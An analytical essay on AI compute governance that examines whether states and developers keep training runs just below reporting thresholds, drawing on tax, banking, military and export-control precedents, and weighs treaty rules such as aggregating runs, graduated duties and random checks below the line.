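Reporting a quantity with a stated error works best for the correction. If the state had reported 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a standard error of 5 × 10^24, its rival would have known from the start that the run might exceed the limit, and the new figure would be within one standard error of the old one. The state has to report the error with the figure, because two significant digits alone suggest a precision that the estimate may not have.

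The EU combines a threshold flag with a quantity. If a developer contests its model's classification, the Commission will consider how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a better case than one whose model used 10^26. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides.

States that don't want to disclose a figure could use a third answer, "too close to call", for estimates between, say, 8 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The rival in the earlier information calculations would learn only slightly more on average, 1.0 bits instead of 0.8. But a state that gave the third answer would reveal 4.5 bits, more than twice what it would reveal by reporting a bin that spans a factor of ten, because so few runs are that close to the limit. Such a state might prefer to give that answer only to the inspectorate.

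A state that had published a flag with a sealed figure could also correct the figure without revealing it. The state would publish a second commitment and prove that the two sealed numbers differ by less than an agreed maximum, such as 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The rival would learn that the state had made a small correction. But if the correction changed the flag from "below" to "above", the rival could work out that the total was between 1.00 and 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, a range almost as precise as the figure the state had tried to keep secret.

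## Do those who report stay just below reporting lines?

A training run can end up just below a line by accident or by design. Economists with access to exact figures have found that many firms stay just below lines that bring closer inspection or extra duties. Bank customers split cash deposits to stay below such lines, and Nvidia has designed chips to fall below export thresholds. Russia and Belarus once declared a military exercise 300 troops short of a line. Nobody appears to have published a sound test of whether AI developers do this with training runs.

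### The incentive

Suppose crossing a reporting line imposes a fixed burden K on a state, made up of the extra paperwork and inspections and the harm from what a rival learns. A state that wants a run slightly above the line can accept K and train the model it wants, or stay just below the line and train a weaker one. It will stay below whenever the value it loses by doing so is less than K.

To see how many states this affects, assume that the loss from stopping at the line is:

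loss = 50 × (log10(preferred size ÷ line))²

Suppose the line is at 10^26 FLOP and a state saves K = $2 million by staying below it. A state that would prefer a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP loses only $0.3 million by stopping at the line. The loss reaches $2 million when the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the preferred run and the line is 0.2, which means a run about 1.6 times the line. Every state that would prefer a run between 1 and 1.6 times the line therefore stays below it.

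The formula squares the logarithm because a state usually loses little by departing slightly from the best size. The last few percent of a run improve the model slightly but also cost money, so a state that gives them up loses almost nothing overall. Even a very small K therefore causes some bunching, which is an unusual concentration of amounts just below the line. The table assumes that states' preferred sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP.

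| Cost of crossing (K) | Largest preferred run that stays below, relative to the line | Share of all runs that move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.05 times | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1.6 times | 5% |
| 8 | 2.5 times | 10% |
| 50 | 10 times | 25% |

The dollar amounts are invented, and K could be much larger for a state than for a company. If a state wants to hide its schedule, its first "above" flag may harm it far more than the paperwork would. But a state that wants to look powerful might be glad to cross the line.

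Staying below a compute line is also easy, because the operator of the example site could end a run within 1% of any line it chose.

### Reporting lines, limits and bins

A limit gives states a different incentive from a reporting line. A state that wants a run ten times the size of a reporting line will usually cross the line and file the report, but if the line is a limit, the state has to stop there or break the agreement. Many runs just below a limit may therefore mean only that the limit works, whereas many just below a reporting line mean that the agreement is losing information about the runs it was meant to cover.

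If states had to report the compute used in every run, however small, they could not avoid reporting a run by making it slightly smaller, so they would have no incentive to stay just below a reporting line. They would still want to stay below a limit on compute, or appear to. They would also have a reason to stay below any line above which inspections became more frequent, even if the reporting duty stayed the same.

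Bins can create several such lines. A bin's edge matters more if crossing it changes the chance of inspection than if it changes only the label on the form, which matters little except to a state that minds its rival seeing the higher label. In the earlier example, an inspectorate that concentrated on the bin from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would examine 80% of the runs there and none below it. If a state lost 1 from an inspection, in the units used above, it would lose 0.8 on average by entering that bin. States that preferred runs of up to about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP would then stay below 5 × 10^25. The example run of 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP would be slightly too large for such a reduction to be worthwhile.

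Flags make bunching hard to see. Suppose states want to carry out 200 runs, with the same even spread as before, and K is 2. If nobody avoided the line, about two runs would fall between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. With avoidance, ten more would fall in that range, and none would fall between 1 and 1.6 times the line. An inspectorate with exact figures would notice at once, because 12 or more runs would fall just below the line by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

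With flags, the inspectorate would see only that 160 runs were below the line. Even if it knew to expect 150, which it could hardly learn from flags, chance alone would produce 160 or more about 6% of the time. Bins that each span a factor of ten would help only a little. The inspectorate would see 60 runs instead of 50 in the bin below the line and 40 instead of 50 in the bin above, but an ordinary difference in what states wanted to train could explain both.

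### Spanish firms and the tax inspectors

Spain provides a good test, because one of its lines changes how closely tax inspectors look at a firm and almost nothing else. In 1995, the Spanish tax authority set up a special unit for firms with annual revenue above about €6 million. Firms on both sides of the line pay the same taxes at the same rates and file the same information, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified.

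Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied the accounts of 285,570 firms that reported between €3 million and €9 million in revenue at some point from 1995 to 2007. They divided the firms into narrow revenue groups and fitted a smooth curve to the number in each group, leaving out the groups near €6 million. The curve estimates how many firms would have reported each amount if there had been no line at €6 million. Compared with this estimate, they found a clear excess of firms just below €6 million and a shortage just above.

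Because of the line, firms near it reported on average about €94,000 (1.6%) less revenue, counting those that did not react. The firms that did react reported between €276,000 and €520,000 less (4.6% to 8.7%). Many firms stayed just above €6 million even though they might have gained by reporting slightly less. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez think that adjusting was too costly for some, and that closer monitoring made little difference to others.

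The firms seem to have cared about the monitoring in particular. Spain also offered small firms a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower, but the two economists found no bunching below the line for that benefit. Bunching below the €6 million line was strongest among manufacturers and wholesalers, whose sales to other businesses leave records that auditors can compare. It was weaker among shops and restaurants, which sell mostly to the public. The same pattern might appear under a compute agreement, with states trying hardest to stay below an inspection line at the sites where inspectors have the best power and usage records.

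Some firms probably lied about their revenue instead of doing less business. If firms just below the line had really produced less, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez would expect them to spend a smaller share of revenue on both materials and wages than firms above it. Instead, they reported spending a larger share on materials and a smaller share on wages. Both differences fit tax evasion, since a firm can save tax by exaggerating its purchases and paying some wages off the books. The two economists caution that this comparison doesn't prove what caused the differences.

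The Spanish firms all had to report exact amounts, but this did not stop them from avoiding the inspectors. The exact figures did let outsiders detect the avoidance and estimate its extent. They could not have done so if firms had reported only whether they were above €6 million.

### French firms with 49 employees

In France, the important line is 50 employees. A firm that reaches it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and report its labour contracts to the government every month. Laying off ten or more people at once also becomes more expensive.

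*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 in manufacturing. The number of firms normally falls steadily as size increases, but in France it bulges from about 46 employees and drops sharply between 49 and 50. The United States has no such bulge.

Firms with far more than 50 employees are also rarer than the normal pattern predicts, which a fixed cost alone would not explain. Garicano and colleagues conclude that most of the burden grows with the size of the firm, and estimate that it is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. A compute agreement could have the same effect. If monitoring made each operation above the line a few percent more expensive, states would plan somewhat smaller runs even when they could not stay below the line.

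The economists also estimate that the French rules cost 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely, partly because some of the best-run firms stay too small. Smaller training runs could be a loss or a benefit, depending on one's view of large models. A group like MIRI would presumably be pleased if a reporting line discouraged runs that its treaty did not yet ban.

The French case shows that measurement error can hide bunching. French laws count employees in different ways, and tax records give an average over four dates in the year, so a firm with 49 employees under one definition might have 51 under another. Garicano and colleagues calculated what the distribution of firm sizes would look like with different amounts of error. The bunching was visible with a typical error of about 15%, but almost impossible to see with 50%.

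### Cash deposits below $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. They filed about 21.5 million such reports in 2025, according to Orrick (2026). The duty to report dates from 1970, and the threshold was still $10,000 in July 2026. Depositing more than $10,000 is legal, so the report is the main thing a customer might want to avoid.

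Some bank customers stay below the reporting line by splitting their money into smaller deposits. This is called structuring, and FinCEN gives the example of someone who deposits $9,900 on several different days. Congress made it a crime in the 1980s, after drug traffickers in Miami hired large groups of people, known as "smurfs", to carry cash from bank to bank. Structuring is punishable by up to five years in prison. The Justice Department prosecuted 1,126 people in 787 structuring cases between 2009 and 2014, according to Lincoln Daily News.

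FinCEN describes a man who deposited more than $540,000 at several banks in the same county, in amounts between $9,000 and $9,900. He said in court that he knew nothing about the reporting rule. But while a bank was preparing a report on him, he told the teller he thought banks did this only for amounts above $10,000. She said they completed the form at $10,000 and above, and his later deposits were all smaller. A jury convicted him of nearly 60 offences.

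Criminal cases prove that people structure deposits, but they don't show how common it is, because the police find only some offenders. Banks' reports of suspicious activity cover many more customers. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) examines ten years of these reports and finds a statistically significant increase in structuring after many cash businesses closed in spring 2020. Criminals had probably been mixing their money with the takings of such businesses, whose owners have a plausible reason for large deposits and so may not mind the bank reporting them. When the businesses closed, the criminals lost that excuse and had to make smaller deposits. The reports record what bank staff suspected, so some of the customers may have been innocent.

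A state with large commercial data centres has a similar choice. It can keep a run below the reporting line, or declare a large amount of computation and falsely claim that it all served customers. If inspectors made one method harder, they should expect states to use the other more.

When a reporting line moves, the incentive to stay just below it moves too. Since early 2025, FinCEN has required some businesses near the Mexican border, such as money transmitters and cheque cashers, to report much smaller cash transactions. Under the latest order, in force from 3 September 2026, they must report amounts from $1,000 to $10,000. FinCEN has encouraged the same businesses to report customers who seem to be staying below $1,000, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026).

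Splitting would be a problem for compute too. A developer could rent 6 × 10^25 FLOP from one cloud company and 5 × 10^25 from another, and each company would see a customer well below 10^26. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose a scheme that borrows from banking, in which American cloud companies would verify the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of computation. They warn that the companies would have to cooperate with one another and with the government to limit evasion.

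### The Zapad exercise of 2017

The Vienna Document, a political agreement on military transparency among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), sets similar reporting lines. Under the 2011 version, a state must give six weeks' notice of an exercise with more than 9,000 troops, according to The Strategist's *Zapad 2017*. At 13,000 troops, it must also invite foreign observers.

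In September 2017, Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise called Zapad and declared 12,700 troops, 2.3% below the observation line. Belarus gave the figure in its formal notice to the OSCE. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* breaks it down into 7,200 Belarusian troops, 3,000 Russians in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. According to DW, Alexander Grushko, Russia's ambassador to NATO, told reporters that there would be formal observation only if the exercise met the threshold.

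*Zapad-2017*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, states that the two countries chose the figure to avoid foreign monitoring. That inference is reasonable, but a planner might instead have cut a slightly larger exercise to fit below the line, which the Vienna Document allows. The two countries also face the more serious accusation that the figure was false.

NATO claimed afterwards that nearly 100,000 troops had taken part, from the Arctic to eastern Ukraine. *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games* (Nordwall, 2017) reports that Grushko disputed this and objected to what NATO countries were counting. The Strategist used open sources to estimate about 48,000. Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* called predictions of 100,000 massively exaggerated, but said Russia's claim of fewer than 13,000 was certainly false. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, warned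 that the figure of 100,000 might become a lasting myth.

These totals differ by a factor of almost eight, which is too much for ordinary counting errors to explain. Part of the dispute was over which activities belonged to the exercise. Troops who train elsewhere in the same week under a different name may or may not count, much as a state might present one large AI training project as several small ones. Foreign observers could have settled some of this, but the declared figure meant that Russia and Belarus did not have to invite them. Zapad is also only one exercise, and showing that states generally stay below 13,000 would require the declared sizes of many exercises and a reasonable estimate of how large they would otherwise have been.

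On 10 February 2022, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used the Vienna Document to ask Belarus how many troops, tanks and artillery pieces were taking part in Union Resolve, another exercise with Russia. Belarus answered with a flag, saying that the exercise was below the reporting threshold, according to the encyclopaedia article *Vienna Document*. Estonian officials called the answer insufficient. The Russian ambassador in Belarus had said there was nothing to worry about because the forces were below the limit. Two weeks after the request, Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus.

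### Chips designed for export thresholds

Nvidia has openly designed chips to fit American export rules. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and whose speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers they processed, was at least 4,800.

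The Nvidia A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks, Nvidia announced a version for Chinese customers, the A800, with the same computing speed but a data rate of only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later cut the data rate of the faster H100 from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result as the H800.

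Nvidia reduced connection speed, the feature its customers could most easily do without. Slower connections make it harder to train a model on many chips at once, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023, the Commerce Department removed the condition on data exchange and added one on computing performance per unit of chip area, so the new rule covered both chips.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 on the measure of speed, 1.3% below the new rule's threshold of 2,400, one of several it set. The H20 moves data in and out of its memory faster than the H100 does, which is very useful for running finished models, but the 2023 rule did not measure this.

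A compute agreement that measured clusters only in FLOP/s would encourage similar designs. A state could keep a site's peak rate just below the line and improve the memory or the connections instead, which would raise utilisation and let the chips do more useful work.

### Lawful design and concealment

The people and governments in these cases did quite different things, and only some broke a rule. The table compares their actions with what a state could do under a compute agreement.

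| Conduct | Example | Equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a smaller size | A French firm stays at 49 employees | A state ends a run at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Changing what the rule measures | Nvidia slows the connections of the A800 | A developer moves work into a stage of training that the rule doesn't count |
| Splitting one activity | A customer makes several deposits of $9,900 | A state reports parts of one run as separate runs |
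| Giving a false amount | A Spanish firm hides revenue | A state leaves operations out of its total |

Ending a training run early to stay below the line is lawful, and the party that wrote the rule may welcome it. Garicano and colleagues describe staying small as a legal way for firms to avoid the French regulations. Moving work into a stage that isn't counted is also lawful, but it defeats the purpose of the agreement if the model ends up just as capable. Reporting a false total is concealment, regardless of where the line is set.

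Splitting is harder to classify, because a state might have good reasons to train several models or use several sites. American banking law classifies it by purpose. The regulation quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring* covers transactions of any amount, at any number of banks and on any number of days, if the customer's purpose is to evade the reporting duty. Someone who deposits $9,900 because that is what their shop earned has done nothing wrong. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed that banks need not report a transaction as suspicious only because it is close to $10,000, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025).

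A purpose test would be difficult to apply to a state. The depositor revealed his intent by questioning the teller, but a government doesn't need to explain its plans to an inspector, and it can usually find an engineering reason for the size of a run. Inspectors could more easily judge whether several declared runs contributed to the same model, because they can check the code and data if they have access to both.

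### Do AI developers do it?

There appears to be no sound study of whether developers keep their training runs just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. They have some reason to, since European and Californian laws impose extra duties on developers that cross these thresholds.

Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds difficult to circumvent because using less compute produces a weaker model. That is a good argument about large reductions, but a developer that stopped just below the line would give up very little. If algorithms kept improving at the threefold yearly rate mentioned earlier, even a developer that wanted to use 1.6 times the line could stay below it and make up the difference by waiting about five months.

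The argument also depends on which computation counts. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other work after pre-training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training computation would. They would count only pre-training, partly so that developers don't have to repeat the calculation for every new version. A developer could therefore keep pre-training below the line and use later work to make up for the smaller training run. Heim and Koessler would rely on tests of the finished model to catch this, but developers might never have to run those tests on a model below the line.

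Researchers would struggle to detect bunching even if it were common, because there are so few large models. Suppose they had exact totals for 60 models spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, and the reporting line was 10^26. They would expect about three models between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26. If half of the developers that wanted to use 1 to 1.6 times the line stayed just below it instead, there would be about six. But chance would produce six or more about 7% of the time, so the researchers could not confidently rule out a coincidence. The Spanish study had almost 5,000 times as many firms as this example has models.

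Researchers also have to rely on outside estimates for many models because they don't have exact totals. Suppose 95% of these estimates were within a factor of two of the truth. If three developers had stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimates would probably place only one of them between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26. The developers that disclose their totals may also be the ones that aren't deliberately staying just below a reporting line.

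Developers at the frontier also pass each line quickly. If a company's largest run grew smoothly by a factor of five each year, it would want a run of between 1 and 1.6 times the line for only about three and a half months, and it might well not start a large run in that time. Smaller developers grow more slowly or have fixed budgets, so they could be tempted to stay just below a line for longer, but outsiders know less about their training. Rules can also be short-lived. The American reporting duty lasted less than 15 months.

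A single model just below a threshold would be weak evidence that its developer was avoiding the reporting rule. Developers plan runs around budgets, available chips and delivery dates, and any of these could produce a total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A planning document that mentioned the threshold would be good evidence of avoidance, as would a run that the developer shortened after learning of the rule.

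The European Commission's AI Office is probably best placed to look for a pattern, because it can request training figures even for models below 10^25 FLOP. It would still have few models to compare, but it could see which developers ended up close to the line more than once and ask them why.

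## Which rules weaken the incentive to stay just below a line?

Staying just below a line makes sense if crossing it brings a sudden burden and inspectors ignore work below it. Negotiators can write rules that count split runs as one, increase duties gradually with size, require checks on some work below the line, punish splitting, or move the line. These rules reduce the incentive or shift it to smaller runs, but don't remove it. Most also require inspectors to know more about small runs than they could learn from a flag.

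### Adding related runs together

Suppose a state does two training runs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP each under a limit of 10^26. It truthfully flags both as "below", although they add up to 1.2 × 10^26. The table shows what an inspector could infer about the total from each form of report.

| Report on each run | What follows for the sum |
|---|---|
| Below 10^26 | Below 2 × 10^26 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
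| 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 |
| 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

Only the narrow bin and the exact figure show that the sum is over the limit. The state could instead add up the runs itself and report a single flag for the total, so that its rival would learn only whether the total is over the limit. But an inspector checking that flag would still need both figures, or sealed versions of them, and evidence of how the runs were related.

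The parties also have to decide when two runs count as one. If they added up every run in a country, a limit on single runs would become a cap on the country's total training compute. Two unrelated models trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each are presumably less worrying than one trained with 1.2 × 10^26. The sum matters when one run contributes to the other's model, most obviously when the second run continues training the first run's parameters.

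Distillation is harder to classify. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends counting rules that let developers leave out the computation that trained the imitated model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would include it, along with all other computation used to develop the final system. They argue that a narrow count lets developers make a project look small. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek partly distilled into it.

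Their rule would raise almost every total, because it also counts repeated operations and abandoned versions of a model. Egan and Heim suggest that developing a model could take two to four times as much computation as training it. On that basis, the example run of 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 1.4 to 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP and break the limit. Negotiators who adopt a broad counting rule therefore have to raise the limit too, or they will ban runs they meant to allow.

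Casper and colleagues would exempt models and data that a developer obtains free from public sources. A developer could exploit this by publishing a half-trained model and restarting the count from there, so they suggest still counting anything the developer released in, say, the six months before the project began. That creates a new line, since a developer could wait seven months before starting the project. A treaty could drop the time limit and count every open model from the same country, but American and Chinese developers would then have a reason to build on each other's open models.

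A developer could also stay below a threshold by splitting a project between companies. Casper and colleagues treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. Egan and Heim would have cloud providers identify each customer's owners, using FinCEN's definition, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it. Under a treaty, a state would answer for every company in its jurisdiction, so it would need such tests mainly for joint projects and for computation rented abroad.

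Cloud providers can add up a customer's compute use on their own chips without seeing what the customer runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that this total is an upper bound on the compute used in any single run. If a customer used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, none of its runs on that provider's chips can have exceeded 10^26. This check fails if the customer splits its purchases among providers, so Egan and Heim want providers to share information. A cryptographic method called private set intersection would let two companies identify shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. Competition law may restrict such cooperation, and Egan and Heim have asked the US government to publish guidance on it.

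Developers would have to disclose much more than a total to show which work belongs together. Casper and colleagues call for developers to describe each activity in an itemised report, explain its purpose and justify every estimate and exemption. They acknowledge that this would be burdensome and that sharing sensitive information with regulators carries a security risk. A state's itemised reports would show how many runs it carried out and how it divided its computation between making data, training and testing. It would probably agree to give these reports only to an inspectorate, while its rival received a flag for each combined total.

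Aggregation deals only with splitting. A state that trains a single model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP has nothing to add to it.

### Adding sites together

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also has an aggregation rule for hardware. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them, or work together over a network. States may not break up clusters to avoid registering them, or rotate unregistered chips among sites to defeat monitoring.

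Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that lines drawn around individual sites may not be enough on their own, because developers can spread computation over many small sites. He recommends several countermeasures:

- a registry that tracks who holds each chip, with checks on its location
- rewards and protection for whistleblowers
- a line for memory beside the one for computing speed, so that a site must register if it exceeds 16 H100s in either
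- challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at short notice
- financial investigation of large hardware purchases

In a location check, a chip would exchange coded messages with servers at known places, and the signal's travel time would show the farthest the chip could be from each server. Many chips already in use can't do this. Rahman expects whistleblower programmes to work well against companies but poorly against states, because one country's programme can't easily reach people inside another government's project. He rates the registry, the memory line and challenge inspections as moderately effective against a state, and recommends combining them.

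The memory line would add only one entry to a form. The registry would require states to disclose far more, namely exact chip counts and locations. Financial investigators would need no report from the suspected state, but they might struggle to detect purchases made inside its economy.

Casper and colleagues also recommend a second measure, a cost line that applies independently of the compute line. A developer that buys text written by people instead of generating it with a model uses less compute but spends more, which brings it closer to the cost line. Costs would be hard to compare between states, because a government can supply its developers with cheap electricity or chips.

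### Reporting well below the limit

Scher and colleagues put their reporting line at 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of their limit of 10^24. The proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues have the same hundredfold gap between the thresholds for licensing and prohibition.

The gap between the reporting line and the limit makes an illegal run harder to hide. If reporting began at the limit, a state could avoid reporting a run of 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP by understating its size by 4%. With the lower line, it would have to hide 99% of the run or split it into more than a hundred pieces. Scher and colleagues also chose the two lines to fit their hardware rule. The largest cluster a state may leave unregistered has 16 H100s. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, that cluster would reach the reporting line in 7.3 days but need two years to reach the limit.

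Monitoring the band would also show inspectors what small runs can achieve. Scher and colleagues want the treaty's technical body to track these models so that it can lower the limit if better algorithms are making them more capable. They would also restrict runs in the band to a list of approved training methods. Inspectors couldn't detect capability gains or check training methods from a flag or a FLOP figure, which is partly why Scher and colleagues ask for code and data in their draft.

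The band still leaves developers an incentive to stay just below a line, because the reporting burden now begins at 10^22 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000. A developer that had to show inspectors all its code and data and wait for American and Chinese approval might well shrink or abandon such a run. The incentive is probably much stronger, relative to the value of the run, than it is at 10^26 FLOP.

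But the agreement loses less if many developers stop just below a line at about 10^22 FLOP, because Scher and colleagues consider models trained with that much compute innocuous so far. Inspectors would miss only small runs. States will still want to finish runs just under the limit, but inspectors will already be watching those runs.

A lower line also means more reports and more places to search. If 200 runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, moving the reporting line from 10^26 to 10^24 would raise the number of reports from 50 to 150. For clusters, Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents), and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts (about 100 H100-equivalents). A 0.1-megawatt facility fits in a 12-metre container and has no cooling equipment that would stand out from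 above.

Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, states could compromise by reporting runs from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP in a single bin and giving exact figures only for larger runs. The rival would learn that the smaller projects existed but little about their size.

### Early contact

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud providers contact customers who are approaching a line. A provider would count the hours each customer used its chips, convert them into FLOP, and set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the line. The provider would have to verify the customer's identity by the time the customer reached the line, or else cut off access. Egan and Heim expected few warnings, because most customers would use either far less computation than the line or far more. Customers who want thousands of chips also usually have to negotiate for them in advance, so a provider would often know that a large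 project was coming.

A warning does customers little harm, so they have little reason to stay below the level that triggers it. But if the 50% warning led to an inspection, some customers would stop at 49%.

Warnings also reveal how fast a site is training and when it will cross the line. If the example site trained long enough to cross a reporting line at 10^26 FLOP, it would trigger the two warnings on days 73 and 116. A rival that saw both dates could calculate that the site performed about 7 × 10^23 FLOP a day and would cross the line on day 145. Early contact therefore works best between a provider and its own government, or between a state and an inspectorate. It requires only two flags, but someone has to keep a running total of the FLOP performed.

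### Increasing duties gradually

Egan and Heim also suggested light identity checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones only above the frontier line. An agreement could add more steps, so that crossing any one line added only a small burden. The table uses the previous section's model to compare three ways of imposing a total burden of 8 on the largest runs, assuming states' preferred sizes are spread evenly from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP.

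| Design | Share of runs that shrink | Largest reduction in a run |
|---|---|---|
| One line with a burden of 8 | 10% | 60% |
| Four lines with a burden of 2 each | 20% | 37% |
| A burden that rises smoothly by 2 for each tenfold increase in size | Almost all | 4.5% |

With four lines, more runs shrink, but none shrinks as much. With a smooth rise, there is no line to stay below, so runs don't bunch at all. In this model, though, the average reduction on a logarithmic scale is about 4.5% in all three designs, so gradual duties don't make states train larger models overall. Their advantage is that inspectors no longer lose a whole group of runs from just above a line.

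A rule with four lines requires states to report in five ranges. If the lines are a factor of ten apart, from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a report reveals 2.25 bits on average, compared with 0.8 for a flag at 10^26. If inspection instead increases smoothly with compute, states need to report exact figures. For example, one day of inspection for every 10^25 FLOP would mean about seven days for the example run, and understating that run by 10% would shorten the inspection by less than a day.

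Negotiators can't make a ban gradual in this way. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, a run either complies or doesn't, even if the duties below that limit increase gradually.

### Random checks below the line

If inspectors also examine some runs below a line, states gain less by staying there, but the effect is small unless the checks are frequent. Suppose an inspection reduces a state's net benefit by 8, and inspectors examine every run above the line. With no checks below it, states that would otherwise prefer runs of up to 2.5 times the line stay under it. That figure falls to 2.4 times if inspectors examine 10% of the runs below the line, and to 1.9 times if they examine half.

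Random checks are more effective against splitting and false reports, which an inspection can expose. If inspectors check 10% of runs, a state that splits a run into ten parts has a 65% chance of having at least one part examined. Inspectors might be able to tell from that part that the training continued from an earlier model.

If states report only runs above the line, inspectors need a list of the smaller runs to sample from, even if it gives no amounts. Alternatively, they could use a register of clusters to choose a site and a week at random, then ask the state to account for what the chips there did that week. The state would not have to list its small runs, and inspectors might find work it had never declared. But they would also see some permitted work unrelated to the agreement, so the state would want to restrict what they could record.

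### Penalties for splitting

Reporting duties may have little effect until someone enforces them. Egan and Heim recount that from 1972 to 1985 American regulators did not enforce the duty to report large cash transactions, and that few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but so did evasion by customers. A penalty for failing to report therefore also needs a rule against splitting activity to stay below the threshold.

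American law punishes splitting only if the customer meant to evade the report. A state's intent would be very hard to prove, because a government can usually give a technical reason for using two runs or two sites. Scher and colleagues would ban breaking up clusters "to evade" registration, so inspectors would also have to prove intent.

An agreement could avoid the question of intent by always adding related runs together. Inspectors would then need to prove only that the runs contributed to the same model and that the state reported them separately. They could also ask a state to explain a suspicious pattern, such as several related runs just below the line. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that nuclear inspectors may presume refusal indicates a more serious violation.

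The first penalty for a state that wrongly counted related runs as separate could be a loss of privacy. The state might have to report exact figures for the next few years, while other states continued to report flags. The consequences of an honest mistake would be tolerable, and the parties could keep sanctions for repeated or very large violations. To notice a pattern, inspectors would need dates, approximate amounts and some evidence of how runs were related.

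### Lines that change

The right level for a line changes over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the European threshold is fixed, while the computation used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. A line meant to select only the largest runs would therefore have to rise, but one meant to stop models above a certain capability would have to fall as algorithms improved.

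Casper and colleagues recommend regular reviews, perhaps every three or six months. If the limit started at 10^26 FLOP and fell by a factor of three each year, it would be 7.6 × 10^25 after the first quarterly update and 5.8 × 10^25 after the second. The example run would be legal after the first update but not after the second. A state could not stay just below the limit for long, but it might rush to start a large run before the next reduction.

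Sudden changes to a line leave states no time to plan runs just below it, but they can take effect in the middle of a run. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the FLOP lines immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. By day 80, the example run has used 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would already exceed an emergency limit of 5 × 10^25. The agreement would have to specify whether the state may finish the run, must pause it, or must delete the model.

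Lines can also change on a published timetable. Scher and colleagues consider registering clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would give inspectors time to expand their work, but they concede it would also give states more opportunities to hide chips.

Flags reveal more when the line changes. If a state flags the example site as below 30,000 H100-equivalents one year and above a new line of 15,000 the next, a rival that knows the site hasn't changed can infer that its size is between the two figures. If states reported exact figures, the inspectorate could compare its existing records with the new line without requesting more information.

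### Secret lines

Egan and Heim describe structuring as a way to evade "publicly set thresholds". If only the inspectorate knew the threshold, nobody else could deliberately stop just below it. But all the treaty proposals that set thresholds publish them, for good reasons.

A government can't meaningfully consent to a limit it doesn't know, or tell its companies how to comply with it. Suppose the parties knew only that the limit was between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A cautious state would stop at 10^25, while a bolder one might train with 8 × 10^25 and say it had acted in good faith. A state with a spy in the inspectorate would have an advantage over both. States would also learn from experience. If inspectors objected to a run of 6 × 10^25 but not to one of 4 × 10^25, states would know the limit was between them.

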